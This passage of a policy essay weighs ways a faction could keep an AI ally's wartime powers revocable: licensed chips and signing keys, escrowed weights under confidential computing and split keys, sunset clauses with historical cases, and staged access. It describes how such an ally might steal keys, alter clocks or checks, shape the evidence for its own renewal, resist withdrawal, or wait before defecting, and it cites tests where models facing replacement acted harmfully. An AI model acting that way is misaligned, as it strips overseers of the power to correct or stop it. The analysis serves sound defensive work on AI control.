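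Huang's testimony also showed how much inspection depends on the host's cooperation. He said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, in June 2025 after visits to its data centres left the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Ending sales did not affect the chips Megaspeed already had.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing,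 and Nvidia did not comment.

The bill is close to passing but is not yet law. In early November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) listed three chip measures as possible additions to the annual defence bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the Chip Security Act and two companion bills needed to be included in the defence bill. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the defence bill, though Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

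Even if it passes, the Chip Security Act will not give anyone a way to switch chips off. The version that a House committee approved in March would require "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been moved somewhere it is not allowed. The Commerce Department could choose the method, including periodic audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also criticises the deadline, which gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. The rule would cover exported chips, but a faction's most important data centres may be at home.

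A faction therefore cannot count on adding these limits in the middle of a war. A firmware update would be quickest, but the manufacturer would have to write, test and sign it, and even Petrie's optimistic estimate was several months. Someone would then have to install it on every chip. If the AI ally administers the machines, it would have to install the limits on itself. Petrie estimated that the more secure hardware version was two to four years away, and those chips would still have to replace the old ones.

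The faction could add cruder protection in days. Petrie and colleagues suggest that early systems rely on locks, seals that show tampering, cameras, and sensors that wipe a server's start-up memory if someone opens the cabinet. These would make it harder for an accomplice to carry off the machines but would not stop a computation already running on them.

### The launchers sent to Ukraine

Weapons with built-in limits have been used in at least one recent war. In 2022 the United States gave Ukraine HIMARS, truck-mounted rocket launchers that Ukrainian crews used to hit targets far behind the Russian front. That December the Wall Street Journal reported that the Americans had altered the launchers before delivery so they could not fire ATACMS, a missile with a range of about 300 kilometres. The German broadcaster DW explained that the block would hold even if Ukraine got the missiles elsewhere.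 Task & Purpose's *US reportedly made sure HIMARS given to Ukraine couldn’t fire long-range missiles* connects the change to Washington's insistence that Ukraine use American weapons only on targets inside Ukraine.

The limit left most of the launcher's value intact. TWZ's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* reports that the rockets Ukraine did receive could fly at least 70 kilometres and had already had a major impact. It counts 38 launchers sent or promised by late November. The Russian state agency TASS relays the same newspaper report and adds that the changes affected both hardware and software and that neither government commented. The public evidence is therefore one newspaper's account of what American officials said.

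The case supports a modest built-in limit. Washington was already refusing to supply ATACMS, and the modification guarded against someone else supplying them. A faction could similarly build a drone without any part, such as a radio, that its AI ally would need to go beyond the grant. This limit would not depend on a licence or signing key.

The limit restricted what the launchers could fire, but it gave Washington no way to take them back. They would have gone on firing shorter-range rockets for as long as Ukraine had any. The limit also didn't have to withstand a borrower as hostile as an AI ally might be, since Ukraine depended on the United States for ammunition and had good reason to leave the launchers as they were. Ukraine fired its first ATACMS in October 2023, after American policy had changed. Relaxing a limit on a friendly army's launchers is simple enough, but to add one after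 delivery, the Americans would have had to ask for the launchers back.

### Who holds the signing key

Licensed chips give whoever holds the signing key control over the AI ally. An enemy who copied the key could issue permissions but could not stop the faction from issuing its own. The enemy would gain little from this while the faction wanted its AI ally to run. If the AI ally changed sides, however, the enemy could keep it running after the faction withdrew permission.

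If an attacker instead destroys every copy of the key, the chips stop when their allowances run out and never start again. One raid on a signing office could then do as much damage as missile strikes on every data centre. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, which protects against the key's destruction but gives thieves more places to steal it from. Armies face a similar dilemma with coded locks on nuclear weapons.

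Replacing a stolen key may be impossible. The embedded design fixes the public key in the chip's circuits at the factory, so nobody can change it later, not even a faction that discovers a theft. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft unlocks only some of them. In the firmware version, the public key is part of the software, so an update could change it. But the manufacturer's signing key then becomes just as valuable, since anyone who has it can write firmware that ignores licences.

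The AI ally is itself a likely candidate to steal the signing key, especially if the faction has been using it to break into enemy networks. The key should therefore stay in a device that has no network connection and never reveals it. Even so, the AI ally does not need the key if it can get the device to sign. If each block needs one signature a day, a site with 10,000 chips and 10,000 blocks on each would need 100 million signatures a day, so a computer has to produce them. If that computer renews everything automatically, the AI ally keeps running until somebody intervenes, and the faction loses the main advantage of an expiring licence. A person could instead approve each day's batch, as long as the AI ally does not help prepare the figures that person sees.

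A rival inside the faction may be harder to guard against than the enemy, because he may have a legitimate reason to be in the building. Petrie and colleagues warn that whoever sets the rules for such chips gains great power over their use at very little cost. A general who controlled the key could keep the AI ally working for him after the government ordered its withdrawal. He could also threaten to let the licences lapse during an offensive unless he got what he wanted. Requiring several independent officials to sign would make both harder, but only if he had not appointed them.

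A faction that imports its chips may not hold the signing key. Petrie's 2024 scheme was meant to help enforce American export controls, with a regulator approving each user. If a country bought such chips, a foreign government could switch off its AI ally during the war. Unless the country had its own signing key, it would also need that government's help to switch the ally off.

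## Can an AI system's weights be held in escrow?

A third party can hold an AI ally's weights in escrow and release them only when agreed conditions are met. Escrow keeps a grant revocable only if no other copy of the weights exists, which nobody can prove. But the lock is easier to put in place than licensed chips, because the hardware it needs is already on sale.

Escrow could serve two opposite purposes. In what could be called control escrow, the faction or a third party holds the only usable copy of the weights, so the AI ally can run only where it has permission and the grant stays revocable. In preservation escrow, a third party keeps a copy for the AI ally's benefit, as a promise that the faction will not delete it after the war. This means the faction gives up the power to destroy the system.

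### How the lock works

Encryption makes the weights useless to anyone without the key, so the faction can store the encrypted file almost anywhere and concentrate on guarding the key. But a machine normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, note that computing directly on encrypted data can be up to 10,000 times slower. It is more practical to decrypt the weights on protected hardware, meaning processors that shut out even the operating system and the machine's administrators.

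Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design that works roughly like this:

1. An operator copies the encrypted weights onto a machine with protected hardware.
2. The hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result. Engineers call this attestation.
3. The machine sends the signed statement to a key service, a separate system that holds the decryption key.
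4. The key service checks the signature and confirms that the software is the approved version.
5. It then sends the key in a form that only that protected environment can read.
6. The protected environment decrypts the weights and runs the model.

To withdraw the grant, the faction tells the key service to stop releasing the decryption key. That stops the AI ally from starting on a new machine, but a machine that has already decrypted the weights keeps running until something stops it. Google addresses this in a version of its Gemini model that runs on customers' own premises. The machines must stay in constant contact with Google, and they fail closed, meaning that they shut the model down if they lose contact for more than 30 minutes. Revocation can therefore take up to half an hour. Anthropic, by contrast, could not reach its model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

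The approved software also has to come from someone other than the AI ally. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if one party controls how the program is built, the others can't be sure it has no hidden function, such as one that leaks the weights. They propose that several parties build the program separately from the same source code and compare the results. A faction whose AI ally writes most of its software would need to keep some programmers who can do this work without the AI's help.

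Protected hardware also makes the AI ally harder to monitor, because it disables the debugging tools that overseers might use to inspect a running program. They would have to rely on records of its inputs and outputs. They can still switch it off, because whoever operates the machines can stop or restart the protected environment. Cohere's *Security Model* states this about the company's own service.

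### Splitting the key

As with the signing key for chips, spare copies of the decryption key guard against loss but make theft easier. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a key among several people so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose the key is the number 5 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The faction picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 5 + 3x modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The three holders receive the points (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14).

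Any two points determine the line. The first and third holders know that it rises by 6 over two steps, so its slope is 3. Going back one step from 8 gives the key, 5. The first holder alone learns nothing about the key. If it were 0, a slope of 8 would produce his point. If it were 9, a slope of 16 would, because 9 + 16 = 25, which leaves 8 after subtracting 17. Each possible key from 0 to 16 fits exactly one line through his point, so all 17 remain equally likely. A real key is a far larger number, but the method is the same.

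The faction can also replace the shares without changing the key. With a new slope of 9, the line 5 + 9x gives the points (1, 14), (2, 6) and (3, 15). A thief who stole the first holder's old share and the second holder's new one would calculate the key as 10 instead of 5. Replacing the shares regularly therefore forces a thief to steal enough of them between one change and the next.

Requiring every holder to take part is dangerous. In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void an election because one of three trustees had lost his part of the key and counting the votes needed all three. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the association decided to rerun the election with a two-of-three rule. An army under bombardment could certainly lose a key too, since expert cryptographers lost part of one in peacetime.

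The two-of-three rule also means that two holders can run the AI ally against the faction's wishes. Once they combine their shares, the key could remain on the machine that rebuilt it. Shamir proposed a device that makes a temporary copy of the key and then destroys it. The faction would need to protect that device at least as well as the shares.

### What protected hardware costs

On recent chips, the loss of speed can be small. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models running with and without protection on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Protection reduced output by about 1 to 3 per cent with careful configuration, but the loss could reach 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. Training on all eight chips slowed by 10 to 13 per cent. Both researchers work for the company Confidential.ai, and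 they did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker.

Results on the older H100 vary more. Chrapek and colleagues measured losses of 4 to 8 per cent, which shrank as the chip handled more text at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on a single rented chip. The smaller model's total output fell by 15 per cent, and users waited 22 per cent longer for an answer to begin. For the larger model, the figures were 17.5 and 28 per cent.

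The worst slowdown comes from loading one model after another onto the same chip. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, found that an unprotected chip did 45 to 70 per cent more work in this case, so protection reduced output by 31 to 41 per cent. Asad and Grunseid's measurements help explain why the slowdown varies. Protection hardly slows the calculations themselves, but it delays data and commands that must be encrypted on their way to a chip or between chips.

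A faction that keeps one model loaded and has engineers to configure it can therefore use protected hardware with little loss of output. A faction that sets up its machines in a hurry might lose a third of their output, which would give its commanders a reason to turn the protection off.

### The copies nobody can count

An escrow holder can show that it has a working copy of the weights, for example by running it on test questions, but it can't show that nobody else has one. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) compares an encrypted file to a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe unopened has given up its contents, but someone who returns a file may have kept an identical copy. *Proving Erasure* (2019) makes the same point about a server ordered to delete its data, since copying leaves no trace in the original. This matters little for preservation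 escrow, which only requires that a copy exist. But control escrow, the kind that would make a grant revocable, depends on nobody else having a copy, and nobody can verify that.

Whether escrow would work depends largely on where the AI ally came from. If the faction trained it, the weights probably existed unencrypted for months before anyone put them in escrow, and a single careless backup would defeat the scheme. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that would encrypt the weights during training, so that no usable copy ever existed outside authorised hardware. If the system had escaped from its developer and offered its services, as Agent-4 does, the faction would be putting one copy in escrow without knowing how many others existed.

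One partial remedy is for inspectors who know exactly how much memory a server has to fill it all with random data and read the data back, which leaves no room for the weights. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) notes that limits on memory make this sort of proof possible. The proof shows that the weights are not on the server now, but it doesn't show whether the server sent a copy elsewhere earlier.

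Quantum physics offers a stronger proof of deletion, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, the holder of a file encrypted in quantum states can prove that he has destroyed it, as long as he does so before he receives the key. The scheme might suit a sealed backup, but it can't cover an AI ally that has already run.

Another approach is to make a stolen file useless. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) proposes altering selected weights so that the model performs little better than random guessing unless someone supplies the correct values. This protects the file in storage, but the correct values have to be in memory while the model runs, and a thief who copied them from there would have the complete working model.

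### Every site at the front

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes monitoring every running copy of a model as difficult, and keeping the weights inside a closely monitored data centre as more promising. This is harder to do in war, because a brigade whose network the enemy is jamming can't send questions to a data centre 500 kilometres away and will ask for a machine of its own.

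Each new site needs another decrypted copy of the weights and more people with access to it. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights during the war, independently of the others. With 50 sites, the chance of at least one leak is about 39 per cent. A single leak exposes the whole model, because every site holds the same weights, and changing the encryption key afterwards does not secure a copy that someone has already decrypted.

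The enemy may also capture a site. Cohere's protections do not cover attacks that need deep physical access, such as probing the inside of a chip, and enemy engineers could work on a captured machine for as long as they wanted. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes dedicated hardware modules that would hold the weights and perform only a fixed set of functions, with no operating system to attack. These modules would make theft harder, but the proposal does not present them as a complete solution.

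Losing contact is a more ordinary problem. Under Google's 30-minute rule, an enemy could shut down the AI ally at the front by jamming the connection for half an hour. A longer limit would delay revocation further, as it does with chip licences. The faction could also run the AI ally without a connection. Cirrascale, a cloud company, offers Gemini at sites cut off from outside networks, where no live signal could keep the model running or stop it. To withdraw the AI ally from such a site, the faction would need a licence that expires, or soldiers willing to go and unplug it.

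It would be safer to keep the full weights in the rear and give the front a smaller model trained for one job, such as recognising vehicles. If the enemy captured the smaller model, the faction would lose a useful tool but not control of its AI ally.

### A promise to the AI ally

Most existing software escrow does more to preserve a customer's access to code than to control who else has it. A company that depends on a supplier's program can have the supplier deposit the source code with an escrow agent, who releases it to the company if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. The supplier keeps its own copy throughout, and the arrangement does not stop others from having the code.

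The nearest precedent for AI weights is Anthropic's promise, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily in-house for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

One of Anthropic's reasons also applies to an AI ally. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models facing replacement took harmful actions when they had no other recourse. A believable promise to keep an AI ally's weights might therefore weaken its motive to resist withdrawal, though the tests don't show by how much.

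Anthropic's promise covers storing the weights but not running them. The company kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* doesn't commit to doing this for every later model. Anthropic also named no outside holder, so the promise can last only as long as the company does. A faction that might lose the war could hardly reassure its AI ally with the same terms.

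Having an outside party hold the weights makes the promise more credible, but the parties must still decide who can decrypt them. If decryption requires the faction's share of the key, the faction can effectively destroy the AI ally by deleting that share. If it doesn't, others can run the AI without the faction's consent. Splitting the key differently only changes whom each side has to trust.

### Who could hold the weights in a war?

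The end of the Iran hostage crisis shows how enemies can use one third party to hold assets and another to judge whether the condition for releasing them has been met. On January 20, 1981, the United States had Iranian assets moved to an escrow account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1986). Under a declaration by the Government of Algeria (1981), Iran would get the money once Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had safely left.

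Weights are much harder to entrust to someone else than a bank deposit, because they can be copied and the holder can use them. A government that held a complete, usable copy of a system capable of deciding a war would have good reason to run it, whereas the Bank of England could not have used the deposit to build a better army. Both sides would also have good reason to steal the copy.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators could approve a model's release, perhaps with several parties acting jointly. In a war, the faction's own regulator would not be neutral, and a treaty organisation might include the enemy. Mathematics can't make either of them independent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which examines escrow of people's identities in China, notes that when the state appoints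 the key holders, their independence is "institutional, not mathematical".

A neutral government is probably the wrong choice for control escrow. If it had to approve every restart of the AI ally, the enemy could treat it as a party to the war, or disarm the faction by threatening that government. The faction would do better to divide the key among its own institutions, such as the general staff, the civilian government and a court, as long as the AI ally doesn't advise any of them on when to use the key.

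A neutral government is better suited to preservation escrow, because it would not have to act until the war ended. It could hold one share of the key while other neutral governments held the rest and another party stored the encrypted file, so that no single holder could run the AI ally. But the AI ally would usually learn of the deposit through channels that the faction controls, so it might reasonably suspect that the faction had invented the arrangement.

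## Do expiry dates end wartime powers?

Expiry dates sometimes end wartime powers, mostly where the holder obeys the law and the people who must renew the power distrust whoever will use it. They have done little against holders with enough force of their own to ignore them. Expiry dates matter for AI allies because some grants, such as permission to choose targets, involve no key that a faction could hold in escrow. A faction can still attach a sunset clause to these grants, which ends a power on a set date unless someone acts to renew it.

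### Who has to act

A sunset clause makes a power lapse unless its supporters manage to renew it, so its opponents don't have to get it repealed to end it.

In the United States, an expiry date greatly reduces the number of votes needed to end a wartime power. Suppose the President wants to keep the power and every member of Congress votes. If the law has no end date, opponents have to repeal it over his veto, which takes 290 of the 435 House members and 67 of the 100 senators. If the law is about to expire, 218 House members can end the power by voting against renewal, even if every senator votes to renew it.

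In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Gersen analyses how end dates shift authority between institutions and argues that they also help lawmakers learn. Legislators often write emergency laws when they know least about the danger, and the officials who use the new powers soon know far more than the legislators do. An end date makes those officials return to the legislature and justify themselves.

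Kysar (2011) argues that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Lawmakers extend many temporary laws repeatedly, until renewal becomes a habit and agencies plan as though the powers were permanent.

Gersen's argument from information is weak for an AI ally, even if Kysar is wrong about legislatures. After three months of good targeting, the faction knows that the help is useful but has learned much less about the system's aims, because a system hiding its aims would also have behaved well. Gersen's point about the default still holds, since uneasy officials can let a grant lapse without proving anything against the AI ally.

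### Powers that outlast the crisis

In his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly through the two world wars and the Great Depression. As the economics website Econlib summarises it, the government lost much of its added power after each crisis, but never all of it. Higgs called this a ratchet effect, after the tool that turns only one way. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, he adds that opportunists inside and outside government help drive each phase of the process.

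The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Econlib (2014), objects that most of this growth would probably have happened without war. Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet it has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. The F. A. Hayek Program points out that in Higgs's own theory a crisis is not enough by itself, because the ideological climate can check the expansion or encourage it. Some wartime powers do end. Congress put an expiry date on Lend-Lease, extended it a year at a time, and did not extend it again after the war.

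Cowen's objection is about the total size of government, but a faction needs to know whether a particular grant will end. The American laws of 2001 are more relevant to that question.

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them twice, for a few weeks each time, while it argued, and in March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two, which covered business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, got new end dates. A 2004 power to watch a suspected foreign terrorist with no known link to any group also got a new end date. Congress kept renewing these three powers until March 2020, when the two chambers could not agree on changes and let them lapse. Investigators could still use them in cases that had begun earlier.

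Of 17 powers with an end date, 14 became permanent within five years and the other three lasted between 15 and 18 years. The end dates forced Congress to debate the powers repeatedly and led to some amendments, but they were a slow and usually unsuccessful way to end the powers.

The Authorization for Use of Military Force, which Congress passed on September 14, 2001, had no end date. It let the President use force against those he determined had carried out or aided the September 11 attacks, or had harboured those who did. Goldsmith (2026), in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*, recalls that many members of Congress believed they were authorising force only against groups with an actual connection to the attacks. The authorization became the central legal basis for a quarter-century of operations against terrorist organisations, including Islamic State, which did not exist under that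 name in 2001. Dixon, in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* (September 2026), was still calling for its repeal and accusing successive administrations of stretching it beyond any reasonable reading.

An end date might not have stopped this. Goldsmith thinks the law matters less today partly because presidents have developed other theories under which the Constitution itself lets them use such force. A government that wants to continue can often find a second legal basis when the first expires.

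### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act expired in 2026, while American forces were at war. It let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Congress had created it in 2008, renewed it three times, and set its latest expiry for April 20, 2026.

In March President Trump asked for the law to be extended by another 18 months, citing the military operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Leaves Contentious Spy Law on the Brink of Expiration*, 2026). Votes on that extension and on a five-year renewal both failed, and Congress extended the law only to April 30 (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). It then passed a second extension to June 12, by 261 votes to 111 in the House (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026).

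A three-year renewal of Section 702 of FISA with moderate reforms looked possible until Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the President's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that even the Democrats closest to the intelligence agencies then refused to renew the power while Pulte was Trump's pick. It lapsed on June 12, for the first time since 2008. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted the lapse the day before.

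The opponents distrusted the person who would be in charge of the power, and because it would expire by default, they could act on that distrust without passing a law. Nobody had decided that the foreign threat was over. This is the best recent evidence that a sunset clause can work in wartime, and it is encouraging for a faction that also worries mainly about who, or what, will use the power.

The surveillance continued, however. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that transition rules keep existing court authorisations in force until they expire. A court had approved another year of collection on March 17, 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), and companies that refuse to cooperate face fines of at least $250,000 a day. Yahoo refused in 2008, during a gap between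 an earlier law and Section 702, and the court ordered it to comply.

The revocation delay is 278 days, from June 12, 2026 to March 17, 2027. This is defensible for a surveillance programme, because officials need time to seek individual court orders for the targets they most want to keep monitoring. A faction that copied the clause for an AI ally would give the AI about nine months' notice that its powers were ending.

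Supporters have used the delay to try to restore the power before collection stops. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wanted Congress to act before the new members arrived because he expected them to pass "a very different 702". *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates still opposed a renewal without major reforms.

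### Who decides that the war is over?

A faction might limit a grant to its AI ally by promising it only "for the duration of the war". Somebody then has to decide when the war has ended, and whoever decides may want the grant to continue.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a President to withdraw forces from hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves. The deadline for the Iran war fell on May 1, 2026, when Trump told Congress that it did not apply because hostilities had "terminated". PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) notes that his letter also made clear the war might be far from over. *Government watchdogs to review Iran war* (Gardenswartz and Bull, 2026) reports that in early June federal watchdogs began a legally required review of the conflict, which they treated as longer than 60 days. Administration officials still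 maintained that hostilities had concluded.

Later that month both chambers voted to direct the President to withdraw, which had not happened since Congress adopted the 1973 law (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). But the Senate vote was 50 to 48, and the resolution lacked the force of law (The Week, 2026, *Trump vs Congress*). In July Trump notified Congress that military action had restarted (CBS News, *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*). Another attempt to stop the war narrowly failed in September (Mascaro, 2026, *Senate rejects resolution to halt the Iran war*).

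The 60-day limit is formally a sunset clause, but the President it restrains also claimed the right to decide whether the days counted toward it. If every pause in the fighting restarts the count, an intermittent war can continue indefinitely without reaching the limit.

A 1957 American resolution authorises force in the Middle East against communist aggression. It expires when the President determines that international conditions have made the region reasonably secure, but no President has done so. Decades after the Soviet Union collapsed, Senator Mike Lee was still trying to get the resolution repealed, according to KSL's *Sen. Mike Lee spearheads effort to repeal the country's oldest military authorization*.

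An AI ally would make an honest decision about renewal even harder, because it might supply much of the evidence. The US government says that more than 60 per cent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702, so information collected under the power forms a good part of the case for renewing it. An AI ally that reads the satellite images and intercepted messages would have more influence over its own renewal, since it could choose which threats to report. A calendar date at least does not depend on the AI's assessment of the enemy.

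A calendar date can still become a formality if the person who uses the power can also renew it. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis. Under a 1976 law, such emergencies end after a year unless the President continues them, and presidents continued this one for more than four decades after the hostages came home.

South Africa's constitution makes long emergencies harder to sustain. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, by up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, but each later one needs 60 per cent of the members. A faction could apply the same rule to the powers it grants an AI ally, but a minority of just over 40 per cent could then block an extension and withdraw the AI in the middle of a battle.

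### Rome's six months

The Roman Republic limited its dictators to six months. In an emergency, one of the two consuls, the chief magistrates, named a dictator to carry out a stated task, and custom required the dictator to resign once he had finished it. In Livy's account, which is partly legend, Cincinnatus took office in 458 BC, defeated the invading Aequi, and resigned on the sixteenth day. Romans appointed dozens of dictators in this way, the last in 202 BC.

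The limit on a Roman dictator's term held for centuries partly because he had few means of defying it. His soldiers were citizens who had left their farms for one campaign and wanted to go home. He also lost little by resigning, since he returned to the Senate with more prestige than before.

By 82 BC Roman generals commanded long-serving soldiers who depended on them for land and plunder. Sulla took Rome with such an army, and the assembly made him dictator with no time limit. He chose to resign a few years later. Caesar, who had also marched on Italy with his own army, was dictator for 11 days in 49 BC, then for longer terms, and from early 44 BC for life. Senators killed him within weeks, and Mark Antony passed a law abolishing the dictatorship.

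The old time limit failed once the man it was meant to restrain had an army that would follow him after his term ended. An AI ally that expects the faction to switch it off also has no honoured retirement to look forward to.

### Byzantium and the Venetian fleet

In 1081 Robert Guiscard, the Norman ruler of southern Italy, crossed the Adriatic and besieged Dyrrachion, a Byzantine port in what is now Albania. The emperor Alexios I had an army but few warships, so he asked Venice for help. Venetian ships defeated the Norman fleet near the port that year. The city still fell, but the Venetians kept fighting at sea until Guiscard died in 1085 and the invasion collapsed.

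Alexios rewarded Venice with a charter that historians traditionally date to 1082, though some prefer a later year. It let Venetian merchants trade in much of the empire without paying the usual 10 per cent duty, and gave them property and wharves in Constantinople, the capital. The doge, Venice's ruler, received a court title and a yearly salary. The charter had no end date, so Venice kept its wartime rewards in peacetime, while Byzantine merchants went on paying the duty.

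Alexios died in 1118. New emperors customarily confirmed their predecessors' grants, but Alexios's son John II refused to confirm this one. His legal position was about as good as a grantor's can be, because he only had to withhold confirmation, not repeal anything.

Venice responded by sending its fleet to attack Byzantine islands. In 1122 the doge Domenico Michiel set out to help the crusaders in the Holy Land, and on the way he besieged Corfu. On the return voyage the Venetians raided Rhodes, Chios, Samos, Lesbos and other islands, and in 1126 they attacked Cephalonia. John had no navy that could stop them, and he restored the privileges that August.

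An end date in the charter would probably have changed very little, because John already had the right to stop paying. Venice won because it had ships and the empire did not. Alexios had made the grant because he lacked a fleet, and 40 years later his son John still lacked one. A faction makes the same mistake if it lets its human targeting teams disband because its AI ally does their work.

John's son Manuel I prepared in secret, and on March 12, 1171, his officials arrested Venetians across the empire and seized their goods. In the test of revocability, this cut the warning time *w* to almost nothing. Venice again sent a fleet, but it went home after disease ravaged its crews. The privileges stayed withdrawn for some years, until later emperors restored them. In 1204 Venetian ships carried the crusaders who sacked Constantinople.

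An AI ally differs from Venice in where its strength comes from. Venice had a fleet and a home city before it helped Alexios, whereas an AI ally may have only the force that the faction grants it. The faction can therefore decide, as Alexios could not, whether its ally will be able to resist when the grant ends. But Venice wanted customers and had reason to keep the empire alive, so the two sides could agree on terms. A faction cannot assume that its AI ally would accept any terms it could offer.

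### A date that a machine enforces

An expiry date in law changes what officials may do, but an AI ally in a data centre keeps running after that date until someone cuts its power or cancels its passwords. If the responsible officer is busy, frightened or persuaded to wait, the AI keeps its powers without legal authority. The lawyers meant the grant to end by default, but in practice the people who want to end it still have to act.

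When a machine enforces the expiry date, as a chip does with an expiring licence, somebody has to act to keep the AI ally running. Network access can work the same way on ordinary equipment. Computers commonly identify themselves to each other with certificates, which are signed files that include an end date, and the receiving computer rejects a certificate after that date. The army's logistics server could require a new certificate from the AI ally every day.

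The expiry check depends on the server's clock and software, though, and an AI ally with administrator rights could set the clock back or remove the check. Autonomy could expire daily if the drones were programmed to reject the AI ally's targets unless a human officer had entered that day's code. But no code can make staff stop following the AI ally's advice once they have come to trust it.

Automatic expiry also cuts off access that people meant to renew. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for some 30 million people in Britain for most of a day. Suppose a faction renews its AI ally's access every month and has a 1 per cent chance of missing each renewal through error or enemy action. Over a three-year war, the chance of at least one unintended shutdown is about 30 per cent. With daily renewals, a shutdown would be almost certain unless the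 faction made missing each renewal far less likely. Commanders who have been through such a shutdown will ask for longer terms.

A machine-enforced date therefore makes the powers end by default, but people under pressure still choose whether to renew them. The faction can make refusal more realistic by giving that choice to a body that does not command the troops using the AI ally. It should also avoid a transition rule like Section 702's, under which old permissions outlive the power that created them. Another drawback of publishing the date is that the AI ally knows exactly how long it has to prepare.

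## Can access be given in stages, on conditions?

A faction can grant access in stages and make each stage depend on how its AI ally behaved in the one before. This limits the damage if the ally turns on the faction early. It does much less against an ally willing to wait, because most wars are too short for stages slow enough to expose such an ally.

Under staged access, the faction makes a small grant, watches what the ally does with it, then enlarges, maintains or withdraws the grant, and repeats the process. With the 2,000 attack drones, the ally might at first only suggest targets, which officers check against their own photographs. After a month of sound suggestions, it could direct 50 drones on a quiet stretch of the front, then 300, then all of them. Unlike a sunset clause, staged access requires somebody to judge the ally's conduct.

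### When the ally gains more by carrying on

The ally compares what it would gain by turning on the faction now with what it would receive by continuing to cooperate. Let *b* be the monthly benefit of continuing and *s* the chance that the arrangement survives the month. Let *d* here be the ally's monthly discount factor, which measures patience: at 0.9, a benefit next month is worth nine-tenths of the same benefit now. If *V* is the total value of continuing, the ally receives *b* this month and then, with chance *s*, faces the same prospect a month later:

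*V* = *b* + *dsV*, which gives *V* = *b*/(1 − *ds*).

If the ally turns on the faction, it gains *G* once and the grant ends. It therefore cooperates as long as *G* is at most *b*/(1 − *ds*). *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) derives the same condition, without the survival chance, for a manager and a worker who may be planning to shirk.

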